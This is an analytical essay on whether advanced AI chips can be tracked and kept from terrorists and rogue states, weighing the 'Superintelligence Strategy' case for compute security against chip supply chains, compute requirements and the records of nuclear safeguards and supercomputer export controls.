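# Can AI chips be kept secure, and would governments and chip makers want to do it?

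## What compute security means and what is claimed for it

Compute security is the effort to make sure advanced AI chips reach legitimate users and stay with them. An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, and "compute" means the computing power these chips supply. The most capable models need thousands of these chips at once. Governments worry that such models could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Unlike software, chips are physical objects that people can count, lock up or stop at a border.

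The best-known case for compute security is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, their plan for keeping AI from terrorists involves tracking chips, guarding model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a finished model) and building safeguards into AI systems. Hendrycks wrote of the chip-tracking part, in a post of 5 March 2025 titled *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), that "robust compute security is plausible and incentive-compatible."

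### From design to use

Only a few companies are involved in making an AI chip, though many hands handle it afterwards. The designer, usually Nvidia, owns no factory, so a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. For the most advanced chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors above 90 per cent and TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing at about 90 per cent. Those figures date from 2020–2023, so they are better evidence of the market's general structure than of its current state.

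After the foundry, a server maker mounts the chips in machines, often eight to a machine. The machines then go to a data-centre operator, either directly or through a reseller. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest operators outside China; smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. Renters are the last link in the chain. They buy time on the chips over a network and never handle the hardware. Most AI developers are renters.

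A large installation is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A single server is easier to hide, since it fits in a crate.

A government that wants a rule to apply to every new chip therefore needs to reach only two or three firms, but to know where the chips are a year later, it has to follow them through resellers and operators in many countries. The trouble so far has come after chips leave the foundry. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, opening the hearing on 3 December 2026 by naming three ways round American controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote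 access by renters.

### What an export licence does

The main legal tool is the export licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military or weapons uses. Relatively few of these exports need a licence. To determine whether one is needed, BIS tells exporters to find the item's classification number, check whether the rules prohibit the buyer or the intended use, and look up the destination on a country chart, where an X marks a licence requirement. Unless an exception applies, the exporter must have the licence before the goods leave, according to a guide in the National Law Review. The United States applied this system to AI chips in October 2022, when it prohibited sales of the most relevant models to Chinese organisations, and revised the rules a year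 later. Congress and the administration are still arguing over which chips may go to China and how many.

Officials grant a licence in advance, based largely on what the exporter and the buyer declare, and it cannot stop the chips from being moved after delivery. If the servers are moved to another country six months later, BIS learns of it only if an official visits (an "end-use check"), the operator reports it, or the chip itself provides some evidence of its location. Renting is a separate problem, because a customer abroad can use a chip that never crosses a border. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 for this reason.

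### The 2025 claim

Hendrycks and colleagues define compute security as ensuring that AI chips go to legitimate actors for legitimate purposes. The paper's executive summary describes it more practically as "knowing reliably where high-end AI chips are and stemming smuggling to rogue actors". Rogue actors are terrorists, criminal groups and rogue states, which deterrence may not restrain. The summary's version is narrower because it covers only location and smuggling. The full definition also covers a lawful operator renting a thousand chips to a criminal group, which could go unnoticed even if the location of every chip were known.

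The paper models compute security on the control of enriched uranium, which governments already license, count and inspect. Sastry and colleagues drew the same parallel in more detail a year earlier. Chips and enriched uranium are both made by long, expensive processes that an outsider can monitor, and the quality of each can be described by a number (operations per watt for chips, level of enrichment for uranium). Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making an AI chip have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59.

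The same paper also describes where the parallel fails. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. It gives off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect it the way they detect nuclear material. A thief who copies a finished model's weights can also skip the training run and most of the chips it requires. Nuclear technology has no obvious equivalent of that shortcut.

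*Superintelligence Strategy* sorts its measures into two groups. The first is export controls, which cover licensing, records of who owns which chips, stricter enforcement with larger penalties, and proof that obsolete chips have gone out of service. The second is features in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions and that its manufacturer can often update after sale. The standard example is a chip that reports its location. In the post, Hendrycks argues for firmware mostly on the grounds that an update can add some of these features without an expensive redesign. He also lists two measures that don't fit neatly into either group: physical inspections of data centres and round-the-clock monitoring of them with tamper-evident cameras.

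The paper concedes that the firmware measures are not meant to be perfect. This is reasonable, since a lock can be worth having even if a skilled burglar can open it. But the concession covers only the firmware features, and it leaves open how many chips the system as a whole can lose and still count as robust.

### Where the idea came from

The claim comes from earlier work on governing AI through hardware. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent, because large installations can be detected, owners can keep others from using a chip, anyone can measure what a chip does, and few firms make chips. They credited T. Hwang, who wrote in 2018, with being among the first to see this.

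That paper was more guarded than the 2025 one. It did not prescribe specific policies, and its authors disagreed about which mechanisms were desirable. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), by three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, repeated the warning for a general audience that compute governance could serve safety or entrench authoritarian regimes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang added a narrower target, rogue actors, and an argument that rival powers would want the controls.

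Two later proposals build on the same base, though both exist only on paper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could be made to run only if they can verify that they are near a trusted landmark. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose member states would require location checks and other security features in every advanced chip they make.

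### Why rivals are supposed to agree

Hendrycks argues that powerful states can deter one another because each has territory, infrastructure and AI projects that the others can threaten. Terrorists have much less to threaten, so deterrence does not reliably work on them, and the remaining option is to deny them the means to attack. The chips that a terrorist group might steal or buy are always in some state's jurisdiction, so each powerful state is safer if every other state keeps track of its own chips. Hendrycks compares this to the American interest in Russia knowing where its fissile material is, and the paper cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped pay from 1991 to secure and dismantle the Soviet arsenal.

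The argument does not require states to tell each other where their chips are. Russia needs to know where its own nuclear material is, but it does not have to tell Washington. Chips could be tracked the same way, in national registers that no foreigner ever reads. Each state could also carry out the monitoring on Hendrycks's list, such as cameras and inspections, in its own data centres, though rivals would then have to take the results on trust. Foreign inspectors would give rivals more reason to trust the results, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that monitoring compute may be politically difficult because of the access it requires.

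The argument still has a gap. Economists call an arrangement "incentive-compatible" when each party serves its own interest by following the rules. Suppose that tracking its own chips costs a state *c* and brings it a direct benefit *a*, because fewer of those chips reach groups that would attack it. The state also gains *b* when a rival tracks the rival's chips. If the rival's conduct does not depend on the state's, the state receives *b* whether or not it tracks its own chips, so *b* does not affect its decision and it will track them only if *a* is greater than *c*.

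Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and *c* is 2. If two states both track, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0, so both prefer having the regime to not having it. But if one state quietly stops while the other carries on, the first gets 3 and the second gets −1.

The comparison with Russia shows that *b* is large, but not that *a* exceeds *c*. Hendrycks could answer that *a* is also large, since every government has terrorists of its own to fear, and for some governments that is probably enough. Otherwise *b* has to be made conditional, so that a state that stops tracking loses the benefit of the other's effort. Then only *a* + *b* has to exceed *c*, which is much easier, but each side must be able to see whether the other is keeping its word. Alternatively, one state could pay the other. Under Nunn–Lugar, the country that wanted the material secured helped pay for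 it, so the program is an awkward precedent for the view that each state will bear the cost unprompted.

Rogue states fit the argument less well than terrorists do. Hendrycks includes them among those the measures should stop, but he applies his reason, that deterrence fails, only to non-state actors. A rogue state may also have a powerful friend that would rather see it armed. One commenter on the post, who admired it overall, complained that the paper kept presenting desired outcomes as inevitable. That complaint could apply to the prediction that powerful nations "will want" chip tracking, which can most obviously be checked against China's actual response.

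The parties in the argument are all states, but companies would do much of the work. Nvidia writes the firmware, resellers keep the sales records, and operators would have to let inspectors in. A state that loses track of chips may suffer a resulting attack, but by then the chip maker has been paid and may have lost only its reputation. Chip makers therefore need other reasons to take part, such as penalties, liability, or access to markets open only to trusted sellers. The CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, recommended the strategy to the US government, which makes sense if government has to provide those incentives.

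Recent events fit that reading. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for operators that fail to comply. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes a statement in which he conceded that he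 "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Nvidia may have been acting in its own interests when it tightened its checks in the week of a hostile hearing, but Congress had just changed what those interests were.

### Three words as tests

Calling chip security "robust" means little without specifying the adversary and the tolerable loss. Hendrycks means security against rogue actors, which he separates from the harder task of keeping chips from powerful nations. American export controls and the Senate hearing are mainly about China. Leaks to China are therefore imperfect evidence against his claim, since a state-backed buyer has money and patience that a terrorist group lacks. They are still some evidence, because a front company that can buy chips for a Chinese customer could also buy them for a rogue actor.

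The danger of a given loss rate depends on how many chips have been sold and who gets the missing ones. If manufacturers had sold ten million chips, to take a round number, and 1 per cent went missing, the 100,000 lost chips would be enough for five clusters the size of Amazon's. The same number scattered among hundreds of unconnected buyers would be far less dangerous. The tolerable number of missing chips also shrinks over time, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Heim and colleagues raise this point against their own proposals.

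"Plausible" covers several kinds of feasibility. In the post, Hendrycks calls it politically and technically feasible to treat AI chips like fissile material. Technical feasibility depends on whether a location check or a tamper-evident seal works against someone trying to beat it, and political feasibility on whether legislatures and foreign governments would accept such measures. A measure that meets both conditions can still fail if the agency running it lacks the staff to read the records, carry out inspections and notice when a serial number turns up in the wrong country.

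Whether a scheme is "incentive-compatible" also depends on both whether each party would join and whether it would comply afterwards. A country that hosts data centres might sign an agreement to get access to the best chips, then ignore a local reseller that ships some of them onward. A chip maker might lobby against a tracking rule for years, then comply fully once the fines are high enough.

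## Whom the protection must stop and how many chips matter

Anyone designing compute security first has to decide whom to keep the chips from. Possible adversaries differ widely in how many chips they need and what they can do to get them. A small group might be a few people with savings who buy a server in the name of a plausible-looking company. A criminal network has more money and probably already knows how to move goods through front companies. A rogue state also has territory, so it can run chips in its own data centre and turn inspectors away. A great power has all of this plus an intelligence service that can recruit a chip maker's employees, engineers who can take a chip apart, and perhaps its own chip industry.

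Hendrycks and colleagues plan for the weaker end of this range, aiming to keep large amounts of compute from terrorists and "small pariah states". They give their reasons most fully when discussing how to protect model weights from theft, where they call defence against a superpower implausible. They argue that it could take years of extreme focus and would drive away many of the Chinese researchers that American AI companies depend on.

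Yet the paper's own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Nearly all the practical evidence is about this kind of smuggling. Chinese companies want large numbers of advanced chips and American law keeps many of those chips from them, so smugglers make money from this trade and investigators look for it.

### What evidence about China can show

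If Chinese buyers got chips through a weakness that anyone with money could exploit, such as a reseller whose forged declaration no official checks, that is evidence that terrorists could get them too.

The inference is much weaker when the scheme relied on China itself. A Chinese company with smuggled servers can install them in an ordinary data centre at home and hire staff openly, because the export ban is American law. A terrorist group would have to hide its machines from the local police. Rogue states are more like China, since they too can shelter a data centre. Failures against China are therefore stronger evidence that protection would fail against North Korea than that it would fail against a terrorist group.

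A system able to stop Beijing would probably also stop a weaker buyer who tries the same thing on the same scale. But officials may catch Chinese buyers because those buyers order chips by the thousand, which shows up in sales records and electricity use. A group that wants sixteen chips leaves hardly any trace. Officials could therefore have a good record against China even if small buyers got through every time.

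The two problems are also connected, because large Chinese demand funds brokers, false paperwork and warehouses that a smaller customer can then use. The share of chips that ends up in China depends on how much Chinese firms want them and what they will pay, so there is no obvious way to use it to estimate the share that terrorists would obtain.

### Chips needed to train a model

How many missing chips matter depends on what the adversary wants to do with them. Training a large model takes by far the most chips. The training time in days is roughly the number of operations (FLOP) in the training run divided by the number that the chips perform in a day. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40 per cent of that peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations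 over the 86,400 seconds of a day.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI based the estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels it low-precision. This works out to about 608,000 days of computing on one H100 chip, or two months on 10,000 H100s and twenty months on 1,000.

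The results are different for newer models. Epoch AI also publishes a table that lists each model's training compute and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Three of the entries appear below, with training times calculated from the H100 assumptions above.

| Model | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
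|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 years | 608 days | 61 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 52 years | 5.2 years | 191 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 years | 168 days | 17 days |

Kimi K2.5 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. It scores almost as high as GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute, though this comparison relies on an estimate for GPT-5 that Epoch AI, which made it, calls speculative. Even allowing for large errors, a thousand H100s could now train a model far better than GPT-4 in under six months.

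These times cover only one successful run. A thief with a thousand chips would also need time for earlier experiments and failed runs, and skilled people to do the work. For a terrorist group, meeting those needs is probably harder than getting the chips, but it may not be for a rogue state with universities and patience.

### Chips needed to run one

A group that only wants to use a model can download weights that someone else has trained. Its main constraint is then memory, because the chips must hold the whole model while it runs. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of a larger 2026 model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), of which the model uses 104 billion at each step. At four bits each, all 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, puts the actual footprint at about 1.56 terabytes.

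A server of eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1.13 terabytes in total. That is too little to hold Kimi K3, but two servers have enough. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes running the model on two such servers. The user got it working with one software package but hit a memory bug in another, vLLM. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) nevertheless lists two H200 servers as a verified arrangement. One server is enough with newer chips. AMD calculates that eight of its MI355X chips, with 288 gibibytes each, hold the model with memory left over.

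The common rule of thumb that a finished model needs one server of eight chips is therefore right for the newest hardware, but twice as many chips are needed with H200s. Smaller models need less hardware. Thunder Compute, which has an interest in renting out such machines, says that Kimi K2.6 runs on a single server of H100s or even older A100s. Epoch AI scores that model at 152, slightly above GPT-5.

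AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so sixteen cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The two servers that hold them draw about 10 kilowatts each, roughly as much together as three home car chargers, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

This changes what counts as an acceptable loss. If we again use the round figure of ten million chips sold, and 0.1 per cent go missing, that is 10,000 chips. If one buyer collects them all, it can repeat GPT-4's training in two months. If they scatter in lots of sixteen, nobody can train anything large, so the loss matters little for training, but each of the 625 lots is enough to run Kimi K3. To be sure that no group got a lot, the system could lose at most 15 chips out of ten million. No scheme of licences and inspections is likely to manage that, and smugglers have certainly taken far more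 than 15 chips to China already. A group with the money might not need stolen chips, since it could try to rent some.

### Open weights, better algorithms and scattered sites

What a group can do with sixteen chips depends on which weights it can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can obtain, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on different data, which measure how long a task a model can complete. Hugging Face gives a range of two to five months, according to *Open source*, a news page from AIAIAI.FYI.

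Those are averages over general benchmarks. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the true gap may be larger, and the gap in biology or hacking could differ from the average in either direction. Even a one-year lag, though, would be short compared with the time it takes to build an inspection system. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

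Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that someone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Their paper proposes an international agreement against publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist. That would help, but chip tracking contributes nothing to a rule about publishing. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

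Open weights also blur the division between adversaries. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If a company in China trains a model on chips it bought, rented or smuggled, and then publishes the weights, a small group anywhere can run the model on two servers without ever having had the chips used to train it. Even a government that cares only about terrorists may therefore find that their capabilities depend on how much compute large Chinese developers have and what those developers choose to release.

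Better algorithms cause a slower erosion. The number of chips needed for a training run is *N* = *C* / (*s* × *t*), where *C* is the operations required, *s* the useful operations that one chip does in a day and *t* the days available. If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a third of the operations, *N* also falls to a third, and faster chips reduce it further. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 took 3.6 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out less than three years later, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 1.6 each year.

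That should be an underestimate, because Kimi K2.5 is also a much better model. But some of its score may come from doing more computation when it answers, rather than during training. Moonshot may also have trained it partly on text from other companies' models, and the figure omits those models' compute. If the compute needed falls 1.6-fold a year, a job that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 2,500 in three years. If it fell threefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the job would need about 370.

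Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. The chips in a run have to keep exchanging results, so companies usually put them in one building with very fast connections. Researchers have found ways to let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Before cooling, ten sites of 1,000 H100s would each draw about 1.3 megawatts, compared with 13 megawatts for a single site of 10,000. One of the smaller sites could pass for an ordinary factory, so Hendrycks and colleagues seem optimistic when they write that satellite imagery can easily detect undeclared data centres. Spreading the chips out makes them harder to detect by power use or satellite, but it does not reduce the number required or make a register of who owns which chips less useful.

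### What a limit on chips still buys

Lennart Heim, one of the researchers behind the earlier work on compute governance, answered several of these worries in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from when GPT-4 was the leading model. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that people might train dangerous models on home computers within a decade or two. Heim claimed only that controls on compute would gain some years, not that they would last for ever. He said that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every six months, faster than other advances were lowering the amount required. Large and hopefully responsible developers would therefore continue to have better models than everyone else, and could use them for defence.

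A simple calculation supports the claim that controls would delay an adversary. Suppose that controls cut its stock from 10,000 chips to 1,000. To do the same job in the same number of days, the adversary must wait until the job needs a tenth of the compute. That takes about two years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, and about five if it falls 1.6-fold. Governments could do a lot in two years, such as fixing vulnerable software or improving the screening of DNA orders, but they could also waste the time.

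Limits on chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run. Sixteen H200s hold one copy of Kimi K3, and 10,000 hold 625 copies. That difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants hundreds of copies searching power grids for weaknesses at once, or to a state that wants to automate weapons research. But one copy is enough for someone who wants advice on growing a pathogen, if the model knows enough. Compute security therefore protects fairly well against attacks on infrastructure but poorly against bioweapons, at least once a sufficiently capable model's weights are public.

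The realistic goal, then, is to keep rogue actors from assembling large clusters, and the definition of "large" needs regular revision. Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, and he wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Training GPT-4 would have taken 5,000 H100s about four months. The same chips could now train Kimi K2.5 in about five weeks, so a registry meant to catch runs of that kind would have to start well below 5,000.

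## What controls on nuclear material and supercomputers achieved

Governments have kept registers of nuclear material since the 1950s, and from the 1980s the United States tried to track the supercomputers it sold abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues take the nuclear controls as their model, and credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. That is hard to prove, since terrorists may have lacked the skill or interest rather than the material. But the history of both efforts shows how goods went missing and how people discovered the losses.

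### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its checks, known as safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping. Each country declares what its plants hold and reports what comes in and goes out. About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors compare it with the books:

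material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors count solid items such as fuel assemblies. They weigh powders and liquids, send samples to a laboratory and use radiation detectors to check that a container's contents match its label. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container, and on cameras in the storage halls.

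The IAEA also had to decide how small a loss matters. It defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste during production. If the material is unirradiated, the agency aims to detect a loss of this size within about a month, because a state might be able to turn it into a weapon in that time.

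Accounting alone can't meet that goal at a large plant. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation) at plants of this type, which comes to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. A loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, to give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Operators can detect smaller losses by drawing up the balance more often, and the seals and cameras make up for some of the remaining shortfall.

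Chips are much easier to count. A chip has a serial number, and it is either in the rack or not.

Two other features of nuclear safeguards make them a less encouraging model for chips. Inspectors look for cheating by the state that runs a plant, while the state itself is responsible for guarding the plant against thieves. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also keep their military stocks out of the system. The United States and China are both among the five and host most of the world's AI computing, so a chip regime that copied the IAEA's rules would leave out most of the chips.

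### What went missing

In 1996 the US Department of Energy published fifty years of plutonium accounts, which were 2.8 tonnes short, or 350 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The department blamed measurement error, residue in pipes and rough early estimates. It was probably right, but accounts with a gap that large could not have revealed the theft of one significant quantity.

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium by carrying it home a little at a time. The plant wrote off around 3 per cent of its material as unavoidable waste, and he deliberately kept his thefts within that allowance. The police found the uranium by luck when they arrested acquaintances of his over stolen batteries.

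The IAEA keeps a database of incidents that governments report to it. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) lists 4,626 from 1993 to 2025, including improper disposal as well as theft and smuggling. Most involve industrial or medical sources that could not be used to make a nuclear bomb. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent up to 2019. Twelve of these involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. One of the largest seizures, in Prague in 1994, was 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity.

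No government has reported that a terrorist group obtained enough nuclear material for a bomb. This is a good record, though a theft that nobody noticed would not have been reported.

Governments reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts of material, and more than half of the thefts happened during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. AI chips pass through a server maker and often a reseller before they reach a data centre, so even the best cameras there would not cover the riskiest part of the trip.

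### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear warheads in four new countries. Soviet security had depended on closed cities and watchful police more than on fences and accurate inventories, and now the state could barely pay its guards. That December, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got a law through Congress that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem.

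The money paid for dismantling missiles and submarines, safer railway wagons for warheads, and a large plutonium store at Mayak in the Urals. The Department of Energy ran a parallel programme that gave Russian sites fences, sensors, scales and computerised systems to account for nuclear material. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia.

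The United States faced fewer missiles and a lower risk that someone would steal a bomb. In return, Russia got help with cuts it had already promised under the START treaty, and work for scientists who might otherwise have sold their knowledge. The Pentagon's share of the cost was roughly $8 billion over two decades. Russia's main concession was giving Americans access to check that it was using the equipment as agreed, since some of that equipment was in buildings where Russia made weapons.

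In a separate deal that was closer to ordinary trade, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from warheads between 1993 and 2013 and sold it to the United States as power-station fuel for about $17 billion. A comparable scheme might buy retired chips before brokers do.

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the main agreement on the old terms. It disliked the visits to sensitive sites and the clauses that protected American contractors from liability, and it now had oil money. A narrower agreement followed in June 2013. At the end of 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea and Western countries had imposed sanctions, Russia told the United States that it would stop nearly all the joint work on securing Russian nuclear material.

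This record partly supports the claim that rivals will want to cooperate. Cooperation survived the Kosovo war of 1999 and the Georgian war of 2008. Russia also said that it would keep guarding its material at its own expense, which is consistent with Hendrycks's argument. But it said so after the United States had spent twenty years paying for fences and sensors, and the United States can no longer check whether the material is guarded. Russia welcomed the help when it was short of money, so its example may be a poor guide to how China would respond, since China can afford its own security.

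### Chemical precursors

Controlling chemical weapons is more like controlling chips, because the ingredients have large civilian markets. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s after buying precursors from Western companies. In 1985, a group of exporting countries began to coordinate their licensing as the Australia Group, which now has more than forty members. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on which chemicals and equipment to control, and tell one another when they refuse a sale so that a competitor doesn't make it instead.

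Export licensing makes it harder for a government to buy controlled goods abroad. It did nothing to stop Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, because the sect bought its chemicals inside Japan through companies it had set up. Export licensing would not stop a group that buys its chips at home either.

### Supercomputer thresholds

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for controlling AI chips because they are also computing hardware. In the early 1980s there were few supercomputers, and American firms made nearly all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, Congressional Research Service, 2006).

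American officials defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while those in Iran, North Korea and a few other countries could buy almost nothing. Russia, China, India and Israel were in a middle tier of about 50 countries, where military buyers needed a licence at lower speeds than civilian buyers did. The table gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence.

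| Change | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the threshold seven times in eight years, increasing it nearly a thousandfold overall. From 1994 it doubled about every 14 months. They had little choice but to raise it over time. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

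US officials had more choice about how quickly to relax export controls on supercomputers, but they based their decisions on weak evidence. The 1996 relaxation rested largely on a Stanford University study, which held that a computer's export can no longer be controlled once it has been on open sale for two years. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found no data behind that conclusion. American companies and their subsidiaries still dominated the market, and Japanese, German and British makers worked under similar controls. The administration also had not assessed what Russia or China could do with faster machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (May 2000) found that officials later relaxed the rules based on manufacturers' forecasts of how powerful their next mass-market processors would be, rather than on actual sales.

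Commerce replied to the 1998 report that "foreign availability" was a Cold War concept and that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control. The argument had some merit, but Commerce gave GAO no supporting research when GAO asked for it.

The Stanford study lists features besides power that make computers hard to control, including small size, easy upgrades, a low entry price, sales through resellers and large numbers. It suggests that tracking might become difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, which is fewer than the number of chips Nvidia's customers install in a single building.

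### Security plans and visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* describes the paperwork required in the early 2000s. A foreign buyer who needed a licence for a high-performance computer usually had to sign a Security Safeguard Plan, a list of precautions that became a condition of the sale. The plan could limit who used the computer and require the buyer to keep logs for inspection and accept visits at short notice or remote electronic monitoring. If the buyer was a university or a military body, its own government usually had to certify the plan and deliver it to the American embassy, and the exporter was not allowed to handle the signed document. Officials had also considered remote access long before anyone rented out AI chips. Users who logged in from elsewhere with full access might need to sign a separate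 addendum.

The plans were sensible, but hardly anyone enforced them. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have read computer logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits, and did no remote monitoring. They considered these checks the exporter's job. Exporters did not always know who had the computers. One company sold to foreign firms that resold the computers to customers the company could not name, and another listed "resale" as the end use.

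A law of November 1997 had already required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to middle-tier countries from then on. In the first year, officials completed checks on 104 of 390 computers, or 27 per cent, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). They checked only one of the 191 in China. Beijing allowed no visits until a new arrangement in June 1998, and most later sales lacked the Chinese certificate it required. Elsewhere, officials checked about half of the computers.

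Inspectors noted each computer's serial number, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of military work, such as security too strict for a commercial office. All 104 completed checks found no problems. One check that was still open found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. These checks are too few to estimate how often computers were diverted to military use, and they don't cover the 190 computers in China that nobody saw.

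Even when a check found no problems, it mostly established that the computer was there. Scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what a computer was doing, and the officials who made the visits had no special training in computers. Finding out how a computer was being used would have required experts with access to the buyer's data. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) still found that the visits gave only limited assurance of proper use. According to Salehi (2026), Commerce's inspector general recently criticised the monitoring of some checks in China and Hong Kong again.

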